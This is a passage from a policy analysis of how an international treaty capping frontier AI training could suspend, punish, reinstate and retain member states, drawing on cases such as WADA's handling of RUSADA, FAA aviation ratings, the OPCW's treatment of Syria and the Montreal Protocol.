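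The rule used for Iran would raise v. For example, a suspension could take effect ten days after an expert panel confirmed a breach, unless two-thirds of the other members voted to stop it. Requiring the panel's finding would prevent one rival from triggering the suspension alone. It isn't clear that the US and China would accept such a rule. The five permanent members agreed to Resolution 2231 knowing that it would apply only to Iran.

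World trade law is a better test, because there the US accepted such a rule against itself. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have adopted the rulings of trade judges unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The US complied with many rulings against it. But appointments to the appeals body still required consensus, which let the US block them from 2017. The body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing state can now stop a ruling by appealing. An AI treaty would have to protect expert appointments and budget approval from a single state's veto, just as it protects the penalty.

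Suspending either power would also hurt the treaty. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, only Council members pay for the organisation, so it might lose half its budget if the US were suspended and stopped paying. The strongest pressure on either country would probably come from outside the Council, because each would know that if it were caught cheating, the other might resume its own large training runs. That threat may well deter cheating, but carrying it out would destroy the cap.

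### How quickly members can act

Political decisions took from a day to four years in the cases above. The last column of the table shows how much computing ten thousand chips could do in that time if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The two drafts would cap a training run at 10^24 FLOP.

| Case | Delay before the penalty | Possible training in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe suspends Russia after the invasion | 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
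| UN sanctions return after notice about Iran | 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| FATF suspends Russia after the invasion | 12 months | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| OPCW suspends Syria after the Ltamenah attacks | 49 months | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

Only the Council of Europe, when it suspended Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, acted fast enough to have caught a training run before it passed the cap. The invasion was public, so the Council didn't have to investigate it first. A concealed training run would need days of inspection before anyone could vote. Even the 30-day rule, which diplomats regard as quick, would leave enough time to train a model ten times over the cap.

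Stopping the run and punishing the state should therefore be separate decisions. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets its agency order a pause if monitoring of a declared run reveals worrying capabilities, without first finding that the state did anything wrong. Under both drafts, the agency's head can already tighten compute limits immediately. A treaty could add a similar emergency power to cut off rented computing time and hold back chip deliveries. Taking away the state's votes could wait for a full hearing, since it prevents no harm during the first week.

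A state that the experts later cleared would have lost some computing time but not its standing. Members would also find it easier to approve a temporary measure quickly if it didn't label another government a violator.

### Force under Article XII

Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows measures far more severe than suspension. Any party may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions can include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The article covers parties, states that never joined and states that have left.

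The article also sets limits:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The attacker must minimise harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime.
- It must publish a statement that explains the purpose, names the targets and says what would end the action. It can delay this for security reasons.
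- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, or once the dangerous hardware has verifiably been surrendered or destroyed.
- The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise an attacker that broke these rules.

Other parties agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. Scher and colleagues argue that states already take such actions without a treaty's permission, and cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. They think that an explicit threat deters better than an implicit one, and that written conditions make abuse less likely.

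An obvious objection to Article XII is that it permits unilateral action. The attacker decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the Council reviews the attack only afterward. If the attacker is the US or China, it is also one of the Council's two members. The promise not to retaliate makes it less risky to attack on weak evidence, so the article could encourage some strikes that governments would otherwise have avoided.

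The version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes this worse because its Article II counts any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A hospital group that trained a diagnostic model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and no exemption would meet that definition, and its data centre could in principle become a lawful target. The proportionality requirement ought to protect it, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

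Article XII may also conflict with the UN Charter. The article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run isn't an armed attack. Some governments accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but few extend it to more distant dangers. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Parties to the AI agreement might be able to consent in advance to force on their own territory, but their consent wouldn't bind a state that never joined, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty can't impose duties on a state without that state's consent.

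The legal risk extends to the rest of the agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't contract out of it. Most international lawyers count the ban on aggressive force among these rules. Under Article 44, removing the offending provision can't save the others. If a tribunal found that Article XII authorised aggression, the compute cap and the inspections would also be void. Drafters who want to keep the threat of force could leave it out of the treaty and rely on the Security Council or on separate national declarations, although the US and China could veto Council action against themselves.

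Nuclear weapons limit Article XII more than the law does. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre, or China struck an American one, the strike could start a nuclear war whatever the two countries had promised about reprisals. In practice, the article would mainly threaten states without nuclear weapons, and the states most able to build superintelligence would have the least to fear from it.

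Most breaches that Article XII covers would leave time for an expert finding and a vote that excluded both the accused and the would-be attacker. Developers have already trained many models well beyond 10^24 FLOP without causing human extinction, so a run that crosses the cap isn't in itself an emergency measured in hours. Scher and colleagues could reply that a government with hours to prevent extinction can't wait for a committee, and that may be true of some future system. Article XII could require both the finding and the vote, and keep its exception only for cases where there is evidence that waiting a few days would be too late.

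## Restoring a suspended member

None of the published AI treaty proposals explains how a suspended state would get its rights back. That is a serious gap, because a state with no way back has little reason to keep admitting inspectors. In existing organisations, a full reinstatement procedure has five parts, and each can fail in its own way:

1. **Conditions**, which members write when they suspend the state. If these are vague, members can add demands later. If they are too exact, even an honest new government may be unable to meet them.
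2. **Proof of cure**, which the state supplies. It may correct only what others can see.
3. **An independent check.** The assessors may have to rely on records that the state controls.
4. **A decision by named voters.** Friends may restore the state too early, and rivals may hold out for something unrelated.
5. **Closer monitoring afterwards.** Members may stop paying for it, or ignore what it finds because a second suspension would be embarrassing.

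The Financial Action Task Force's route off its grey list has the first four. Three other cases show how the parts work together.

### US aviation safety ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation regulators against the UN aviation agency's minimum standards. A regulator gets Category 2, the failing grade, if it lacks the necessary laws or falls short in areas such as trained staff, record-keeping or inspections. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the US but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on these carriers' flights under US flight codes.

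| Country | Downgrade | Upgrade | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 30 July 2010 | 1 December 2010 | More technical staff and better organisation |
| India | 31 January 2014 | 8 April 2015 | More full-time inspectors |
| Thailand | 1 December 2015 | 22 April 2025 | New regulator, new rules, recertified airlines |
| Mexico | 25 May 2021 | 14 September 2023 | Changes to aviation law, with technical help from the FAA |

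The downgrades affected airlines differently. Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights in 2021. Air India couldn't add US routes in 2014 and began flying to San Francisco eight months after the upgrade. Thai Airways had dropped its last US route shortly before Thailand's downgrade, so the rating kept every Thai airline out of the US market for more than nine years.

These cases are fairly simple because a country regains its rating by passing the test it failed. If the FAA finds too few inspectors, the country can hire more, and assessors can count them and read their reports. A single agency decides, so no majority vote is needed.

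A technical procedure can still be slow. The FAA upgraded Thailand seven and a half years after the UN aviation agency lifted its own, narrower warning. Improvements don't always last either, as Mexico's second downgrade shows. The FAA is also a US agency, and US airlines benefit when foreign rivals can't expand. This may not have influenced any of these ratings, but if the American AI safety institute rated China's regulator in the same way, China would have little trust in the result.

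### Russia's anti-doping agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports bodies run jointly, declared Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant in November 2015, after investigators exposed widespread doping in Russian sport. By September 2018, RUSADA had two agreed conditions for reinstatement left to meet. The Russian authorities had to publicly accept the findings of Richard McLaren, whose investigation for WADA had implicated the sports ministry, and open the sealed Moscow laboratory so that WADA could get its data and stored samples.

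Russia hadn't fully met either condition. In a letter of 13 September, its sports minister instead accepted an International Olympic Committee report that endorsed McLaren's core findings. RNZ called this a "lesser version" of the original demand. The laboratory was still closed. WADA's compliance committee recommended reinstatement anyway, and on 20 September the Executive Committee agreed by nine votes to two, with one abstention.

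WADA (2018) turned the laboratory condition into two deadlines. WADA had to receive the data by 31 December 2018, and any new analysis of the samples had to be complete by 30 June 2019. RUSADA also had to pass an audit within four months, and independent experts remained at its headquarters and on its supervisory board.

WADA's president, Craig Reedie, argued that without this deal the data might have stayed inaccessible indefinitely. Many people in sport disagreed. The Olympic skier Beckie Scott resigned from the compliance committee, and the international athletics and Paralympic bodies kept their own bans on Russia, according to Play the Game's *Russian anti-doping agency reinstated by WADA* (2018). RUSADA's head called the decision "a conditional reinstatement".

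Russia missed the first deadline, and WADA gained full access to the laboratory only on 10 January 2019, as DLA Piper's *WADA bans Russia from competing in major events* recounts. WADA had promised a strong response to a missed deadline, but once it had the data it let RUSADA keep its status. Its investigators then compared the data with a copy that a whistleblower had supplied in 2017 and found that someone had deleted or altered records in December 2018 and January 2019, after the reinstatement.

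On 9 December 2019 WADA's Executive Committee unanimously declared RUSADA non-compliant again and this time banned Russia from major competitions for four years, according to Jiwani's *WADA bans Russia from major global competitions for four years*. RUSADA disputed the decision. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the finding a year later but halved the penalties to two years.

Reedie was partly right, since WADA did get data and samples that it later used in many doping cases. But WADA restored RUSADA's status before receiving them, so it had to rely on the threat of new penalties, and it imposed none when Russia missed the first deadline. Without the whistleblower's copy, RUSADA might well have kept its status on the basis of falsified records.

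RUSADA also didn't control the laboratory, which federal investigators had sealed. An anti-doping agency can reform while another part of the state tampers with evidence, and an AI safety institute could be honest while its country's defence ministry hides a training run. WADA sensibly made the sports ministry responsible for the data as well. An AI treaty should likewise apply its conditions to the whole state.

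#### What WADA changed

The World Anti-Doping Agency's (WADA's) main reform took effect while Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, was still suspended. Previously, WADA could declare an organisation non-compliant but left most of the penalties to others. Under a compliance standard in force since 1 April 2018, it can propose specific penalties, and disputes go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. To be reinstated, an organisation must correct every fault and show that it is ready, willing and able to comply.

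For some breaches, WADA's *2018 ISCCS* (2018) also provides for further penalties if an organisation hasn't met its conditions after six months. Outsiders then supervise some or all of its work at its expense, with up to four site visits a year, and its representatives can't sit on other sports bodies' boards or committees.

Later versions took effect in 2021 and 2024, and another will in January 2027, according to WADA's *2027 International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories*. WADA approved the 2021 version a month before it declared RUSADA non-compliant for the second time, so the declaration didn't prompt that version. The first version allowed WADA to respond more strongly to RUSADA's relapse, but it didn't stop WADA from reinstating the agency too early in 2018.

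### Syria after Assad

Syria's new government cooperated but couldn't meet the conditions set for its predecessor. When the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, they agreed to restore them once the Director-General reported that Syria had declared the facilities involved in the March 2017 attacks, declared all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolved every outstanding question about its original declaration.

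The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that Syria had completed none of them by 24 May 2026, nearly 18 months after President Assad's fall. Nineteen of the 26 questions were still open, the same number as before he fell.

By then the members had already changed the test. On 28 November 2025 they adopted *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025), which let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". They added that this set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). Qatar had drafted the decision, and 66 other states co-sponsored it.

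The Council had good evidence that Syria was cooperating. OPCW teams had visited more than 20 suspected sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received thousands of pages of documents. In May 2026, with help from the Syrian authorities, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Syria amended its declaration on 15 June to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

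The evidence that Syria had now declared everything was much weaker. More than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones may have been part of the programme, so the teams had seen perhaps a fifth of them. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army was investigating. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Foreign Minister Asaad Al-Shaibani said in October that the old government had hidden or destroyed records. Without those records, the new government may be unable to answer every question about the programme.

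Reinstating Syria still seems reasonable, because its inspection duties continued and a vote at the OPCW doesn't help a state hide weapons. The first results were encouraging. In August inspectors found that stocks matched the new declarations and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting. But politics probably influenced the decision too, since it came a day after the US announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism (AP, 2026). Other suspended governments will surely cite the case, regardless of what the members wrote about precedent.

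Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid rewriting the test by setting a separate condition for each right. A suspended member would regain its vote once it gave access to sites, documents and witnesses, but special inspections would continue until the experts were satisfied that its declaration was complete. Syria ended up in roughly this position. In November 2026 it was still asking for a timetable to end the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy*.

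The extra inspections also need funding. Abdulghany reports that the OPCW's work in Syria needs about €12.3 million more for 2027. The US representative told the Security Council that a trust fund now covered the expected costs for 2026 and 2027.

### What a cure means for AI

A trained model is much harder to get rid of than a bomb, which is gone once destroyed, and harder to remedy than a shortage of inspectors, which a country can fix by hiring. Suppose a state has let a developer secretly train a model with a trillion parameters, using 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in the draft from Scher and colleagues. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up two terabytes, which someone with a 10-gigabit connection could copy in 27 minutes. The engineers would also remember how they built it.

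The reinstatement conditions below are illustrations.

| Condition | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | That particular copies no longer exist | That no other copies exist |
| Custody of the weights | That nobody has used the stored copy without permission | That the state handed over its only copy |
| Repeat testing | What the tested models can do, and whether the regulator now catches violations | Anything about a model the state hides |

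#### Deletion

Inspectors can run the model to confirm that they have the right files, then watch the company destroy the drives. To look for other copies, they need records of file transfers, which the state could edit, as somebody did with the Moscow laboratory's data. The treaty could require large data centres to send the treaty body a daily fingerprint of their logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes them. This would expose later edits, but not entries that were false from the start.

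Deletion also buys only a limited delay. If a developer used C operations in a run that broke a cap of K, and the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold each year, a lawful run could match the deleted model after t years, where

t = log(C ÷ K) ÷ log 3

For a run ten times over the cap, the wait is about 2.1 years. The draft's restrictions on research would lengthen it if they worked. The developer could shorten the wait by keeping a large collection of the deleted model's answers and training a smaller model on them. Inspectors would need to have those answers deleted too, though they look like any other text.

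#### Custody

Deleting a model at once would destroy evidence. Abdulghany similarly wants officials to document sites in Syria and preserve samples before they destroy weapons, so that prosecutors can still use the evidence. An AI treaty body could encrypt and store the weights and divide the key among five members, so that any three could unlock them together. Investigators could then measure the model's capabilities and compare it with suspicious models that appeared later.

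During the investigation, the treaty body would be holding a dangerous model that other governments might want to steal. It should therefore delete the model as soon as the investigation ends.

#### Repeat testing and chips

Assessors can keep testing whether a state's regulator catches planted violations and whether the state's known models have dangerous abilities. Catching the violations is strong evidence that supervision has improved. If a developer has retrained a model to remove a dangerous ability, a good test result is weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because researchers have often restored such abilities with a little further training.

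Inspectors may find a hidden copy more easily by searching for the chips it would run on. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s. Under the US–China draft, anyone could keep up to 16 undeclared. If the developer stored each parameter in one byte instead of two, the model would fit on 13. Chip inspections could therefore stop a state from offering the model to millions of users, but a small weapons laboratory could still run it unnoticed.

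If the developer has published the weights, none of these conditions can undo the breach.

#### Whether to readmit a state that keeps the benefit

If a state that can't undo its breach can never regain full rights, it has little reason to surrender the model's weights or let inspectors look for copies. One argument for a permanent bar is that a state could otherwise break the cap, wait out its suspension and return with a better model than anyone else has.

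Members could instead restore different rights at different times. The state would get its votes back once its regulator passed the tests again. It would wait longer to buy chips or rent shared computing time, at least until lawful models had caught up with the forbidden one. The formula gives a minimum wait of about two years for a run ten times over the cap and about four years for a run a hundred times over. This works only if the cap stays fixed. If members lower it every year to keep pace with better methods, lawful models will never catch up, and they will have to choose an end date some other way.

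## Staying out, leaving, and the value of membership

A suspended state will hand over a model's weights or let inspectors search for copies only if it wants its rights back. If it gained little from membership, it can accept suspension or leave the treaty. How well penalties and conditions for return work therefore depends on how much better off a state is as a member than as an outsider.

### When the threat of suspension deters

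The earlier condition for deterrence also applies to suspension. A state that complies keeps the value of membership, M. A state that cheats gains G as well but expects to lose d × q × L, where d is the chance of detection, q the chance that detection leads to suspension and L the loss from suspension. Complying is at least as good when M ≥ M + G − d × q × L, which simplifies to

d × q × L ≥ G

If d and q are both 0.5, cheating leads to suspension one time in four. If G is 10, L must then be at least 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 to deter cheating. Voting rules largely determine q, and an ally's veto can bring it close to zero.

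L covers only the benefits that suspension takes away and the state can't replace elsewhere. It excludes the safety that comes from other states' restraint, which a suspended state still enjoys. If membership provides benefits worth 15 a year and the state can replace 5 of that, it loses 10 a year, so a suspension must last at least four years for L to reach 40. A government that expects the members to lift the suspension after two years will plan on losing only 20.

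Members may also suspend an innocent state by mistake. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* includes this risk in a similar model of AI developers. Its author has no formal training in game theory and chose the numbers for illustration, but the reasoning carries over to states. If an honest member has a chance w of wrongful suspension, the condition becomes

(d × q − w) × L ≥ G

With w at 5%, L must be 50 instead of 40. A heavier penalty also makes honest governments more wary of joining, but better detection deters cheating without this drawback.

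In the same model, membership becomes more valuable as the scheme covers more of the world's frontier AI. With the baseline numbers, honest developers gain from joining only once the scheme covers more than 36% of frontier capacity. Outsiders get nothing in the model, but outsiders to an AI treaty would share some of the safety that its members provide. If that were worth 0.1 on the model's scale, where membership is worth 0.8 at full coverage, the threshold would rise to about 48%. The first members therefore benefit least from joining, unless they are as large as the US and China and pass the threshold by themselves.

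### States that suspension can't deter

Suppose access to chips makes up 25 of the 40 that a typical state would lose. A state that makes its own chips would lose only 15, so cheating would have to lead to suspension at least 67% of the time instead of 25%. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concludes that nobody outside a coalition of the US, China and their close allies could build competitive chips, because one Taiwanese company makes almost all AI processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies dominate the specialized memory. That is little help if China is the member that cheats, because China is working, however slowly, to reproduce every one of these steps.

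A state that expects a decisive advantage is even harder to deter. If it thinks a secret project has a 5% chance of winning lasting dominance worth 1,000, then G is 50 and L must be 200. If the project succeeded, the suspension would also no longer hurt the state. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty built on economic penalties, concedes that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes total victory is close.

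Members may do better to reduce G through fast detection, which helps more than any plausible increase in the penalty. If inspectors caught and stopped 90% of secret runs before completion, G would fall from 50 to 5. With q still at 0.5, L would then need to be only about 11.

Members would still have to carry out the threat, and leaders might be unwilling to use the most extreme measures, such as military force. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers this objection and answers that governments worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. That seems right for governments that join because they fear AI, but it is less convincing for those that join to get chips, and they might be most of the membership.

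### What an AI treaty could offer

| Benefit | Who would miss it most | What a suspended state could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | States that want data centres but make no advanced chips | Existing stock, smuggled chips, non-party suppliers |
| Cloud computing | Small states and their companies | Data centres in non-party states |
| AI models | States without a leading developer | Models that anyone can download |
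| Safety information | States with small testing institutes | Published research |
| Market access | Developers with many foreign customers | Their home market and other non-parties |

Safety information adds the least to L, because a suspended state would still get urgent warnings and lose only the detailed test results.

Access to models could matter more, even to a major power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a hypothetical deal in which the US has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China mostly monitors American development. In return for accepting the American lead, China might get the previous generation of models or a direct share of the economic gains. Yearly payments would deter China from leaving better than models would, because it could keep any model it had already copied.

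A supplier that cuts off compliant customers also weakens its threat. In June 2026 the US blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models without accusing their governments of breaking any agreement. If a state might lose access even when it complies, it has less reason to comply. It also has a reason to look for other suppliers, which reduces L further. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others have enough capital, technology and industrial data to keep some independence, and suggests they use binding, reciprocal public procurement to give their own suppliers a market.

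The World AI Cooperation Organization could become another alternative for suspended states, but it has announced few concrete benefits, so it probably reduces L only slightly.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes chips the main reward for compliance. An International AI Agency would write safety standards and monitor compliance. The parties to a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that hadn't been found compliant. The model is Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties nuclear exports to inspections. If a state later came into compliance, the parties could reassess it. Belfield suggests four phases:

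1. Every advanced chip gets an identity number, and a register tracks it from factory to disposal. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin.
2. Each holder is responsible for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors check at random.
3. New chips carry security features. One reveals a chip's rough location by how long it takes to answer a signal, and another makes the chip slow down or stop without regular signed permission.
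4. The suppliers withhold advanced chips from states that don't take part in the agency.

The scheme needs only the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that each nuclear-related good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. The controls would also cover less than 1% of high-end chips.

Like the MIRI team, he expects stockpiled chips to lose their value. The loss is eventually large, but it is slow. If new chips double in performance per dollar every two years, a state that loses its supply today will have chips with half the performance per dollar of new ones in two years, and a quarter in four. A secret training run takes weeks or months, so a government in a hurry may not care about the loss.

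A strict cap on training would also reduce the value of the reward meant to enforce it, which is access to new chips. Belfield wants frontier training to continue under supervision, so every developer would need the newest chips. Under the much stricter cap that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could train a frontier model, and older chips would be enough for most of the permitted work.

Enforcement also has gaps. Ansari points out that current export controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after it is sold, or to detect its diversion through a third country. The first two phases would help with diversion, but the chip features in the third phase are years away. Belfield replies that most assessments find smuggling to be relatively small. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. Such an agreement could influence the United Arab Emirates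 or Saudi Arabia, but China would have no membership to lose.

### Market access and the middle powers

States without chip factories can still offer access to their customers. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety rules. The rules would include tests before deployment and independent audits. Schwab and colleagues similarly write that such countries can't legally regulate a model where it is created, but can influence how developers deploy it and what developers must prove.

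Setting conditions for access to members' markets puts pressure on companies instead of governments. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in these markets, and the required tests cost $200 million and delay sales by three months, which loses it about $2.5 billion. It will probably agree to the tests. If the condition is that it stop training larger models, which it expects to be worth hundreds of billions, it will probably give up the markets. The coalition would then lose access to the developer's models, and its own companies would lobby to get it back.

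Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the idea that middle powers can substantially influence frontier development in the US and China untenable. He wants them to prepare their own societies for AI instead. He is probably right that they can't stop development, but less likely to be right that they can't get developers to accept testing, since testing costs a developer far less than losing a market. No single country could do much, though. An adviser quoted anonymously in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, and argued for a coalition for that reason.

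*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that goes much further than audits. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of their AI services. Each time an outsider crossed a defined red line, all members would jointly escalate, first to sanctions, then to embargoes and finally to full isolation, so that no member faced retaliation alone. The treaty would take effect once its signatories accounted for 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The EU and India together would barely qualify, although neither has a leading developer. The threshold keeps early signatories from taking on these obligations in a coalition too small to matter, but it doesn't ensure that the coalition controls anything a superpower needs.

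### Trade limits on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty to penalise outsiders through trade. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A ban followed on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties could exempt a non-party that proved it was meeting the treaty's limits.

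South Korea, which exported both refrigerators and cars, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. The trade rules probably influenced its decision, but their effect is hard to separate from that of cheaper substitutes and foreign money. The rules weren't enough to bring in China and India, which waited for the fund. The Protocol also began with far more leverage than a coalition with 20% of world GDP would have, because states with two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals had to ratify it before it took effect.

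The parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible. AI services are more like the circuit boards and chips are more like the refrigerators, so the trade rule in the certification scheme from Trager and colleagues would work better for chips than for services.

#### Nordhaus's climate clubs

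The economist William Nordhaus modelled a broader penalty in his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*. Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions, let each join or stay out according to its own interest, and looked for clubs that no region would want to leave or join.

Without tariffs, the only stable clubs barely cut emissions. With a tariff of a few per cent, a large club was stable at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff wasn't enough to get every country to join.

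Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate, and suggested changing trade law to forbid it. Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider concluded in a 2021 paper that retaliation can make small clubs unstable, although a large enough club can survive. Other critics object that a uniform tariff would punish poor countries that have emitted little and would conflict with existing trade rules.

For AI, the climate club's failure at $100 may be more relevant than its success at $25, because capping the most valuable new technology is expensive. Suppose a state sells goods worth 20% of its GDP to the club. A 5% tariff would cost it at most about 1% of GDP, since its exporters could cut their prices to offset the tariff. A government that expects unrestricted AI to add more than that would stay out. An AI treaty also might not survive a single holdout with enough chips, whereas a climate club can tolerate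 a few holdouts because every member's cuts still help.

### How states leave

Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give notice and usually say what the events were, but it alone decides whether they qualify. The US used this clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. It hadn't broken the treaty and faced no penalty.

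North Korea used the withdrawal clause after a breach. In March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, it gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and needed only one more day. Many parties disputed this, but the parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still bound. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Heavy sanctions since then haven't made it give up its weapons, perhaps partly because it had little trade to lose. An AI treaty should at least require a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

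Russia stopped cooperating under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, without leaving the treaty. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, although the treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for a party to suspend its participation. Russia refused inspections and stopped sharing data, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The US called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

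A state that suspends its own participation in an AI treaty keeps its formal membership while the other members can no longer inspect it, which is almost the opposite of what such a treaty needs. The treaty could expressly forbid self-suspension and make the consequences automatic. For example, chip deliveries and rented computing time could stop once a state had refused inspectors for three days, whatever legal reason it gave.

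### When the limits themselves should end

Governments may be less tempted to leave if they know how the restrictions will end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares ways to decide how they end. He assumes that NATO's members and China accept a compute cap, that some weaker states stay out, and that nobody can remotely switch off anyone else's chips. He reviews nine treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and finds that none sets specific conditions for ending it entirely.

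He then rates seven possible conditions for raising the cap. "Accuracy" means how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it leaves each state.

| Condition for raising or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
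| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favours progress in safety and preparedness. Because researchers don't agree on how much progress would be enough, he recommends a fixed five-year period during which the cap applies and a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, and the parties must accept them. If the parties can't agree after five years, they can extend the treaty by two years or let it end. He borrows the idea of settling details later from the ozone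 convention, but his limits would apply from the first day.

The fixed period postpones a decision that nobody can make well now. But a government that wants the cap gone can let it expire by rejecting every draft and refusing an extension. Finke also warns that developers who expect the cap to expire will prepare for that day. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer would need 243 times less after five years, so capabilities could jump suddenly when the cap ends. Keeping the cap in force until everyone agreed would avoid this, but it would let the most cautious government prolong the cap indefinitely. Raising the cap in small steps, unless a large majority objected, might be easier for both sides to accept.

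He would also let a state withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider starts building one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave the clause out.

### Leaving after a breach

A state caught cheating will compare suspension with withdrawal. If it would lose 40 units from suspension but only 15 from leaving, it will leave, so the threat of suspension deters cheating only as much as a loss of 15 would. The threat works only if a state would lose about as much by withdrawing as by being suspended.

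One remedy is a longer notice period. The draft from Scher and colleagues sets it at twelve months, three times as long as Finke suggests, which would give members time to inspect, bargain and prepare. But a long notice period restrains only a state that still obeys the treaty, and it delays the exit of an honest member that faces a real threat from outside. A treaty could keep a short notice period for most states and pause it while an investigation is open. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule, under which a state at war remains bound until the conflict ends.

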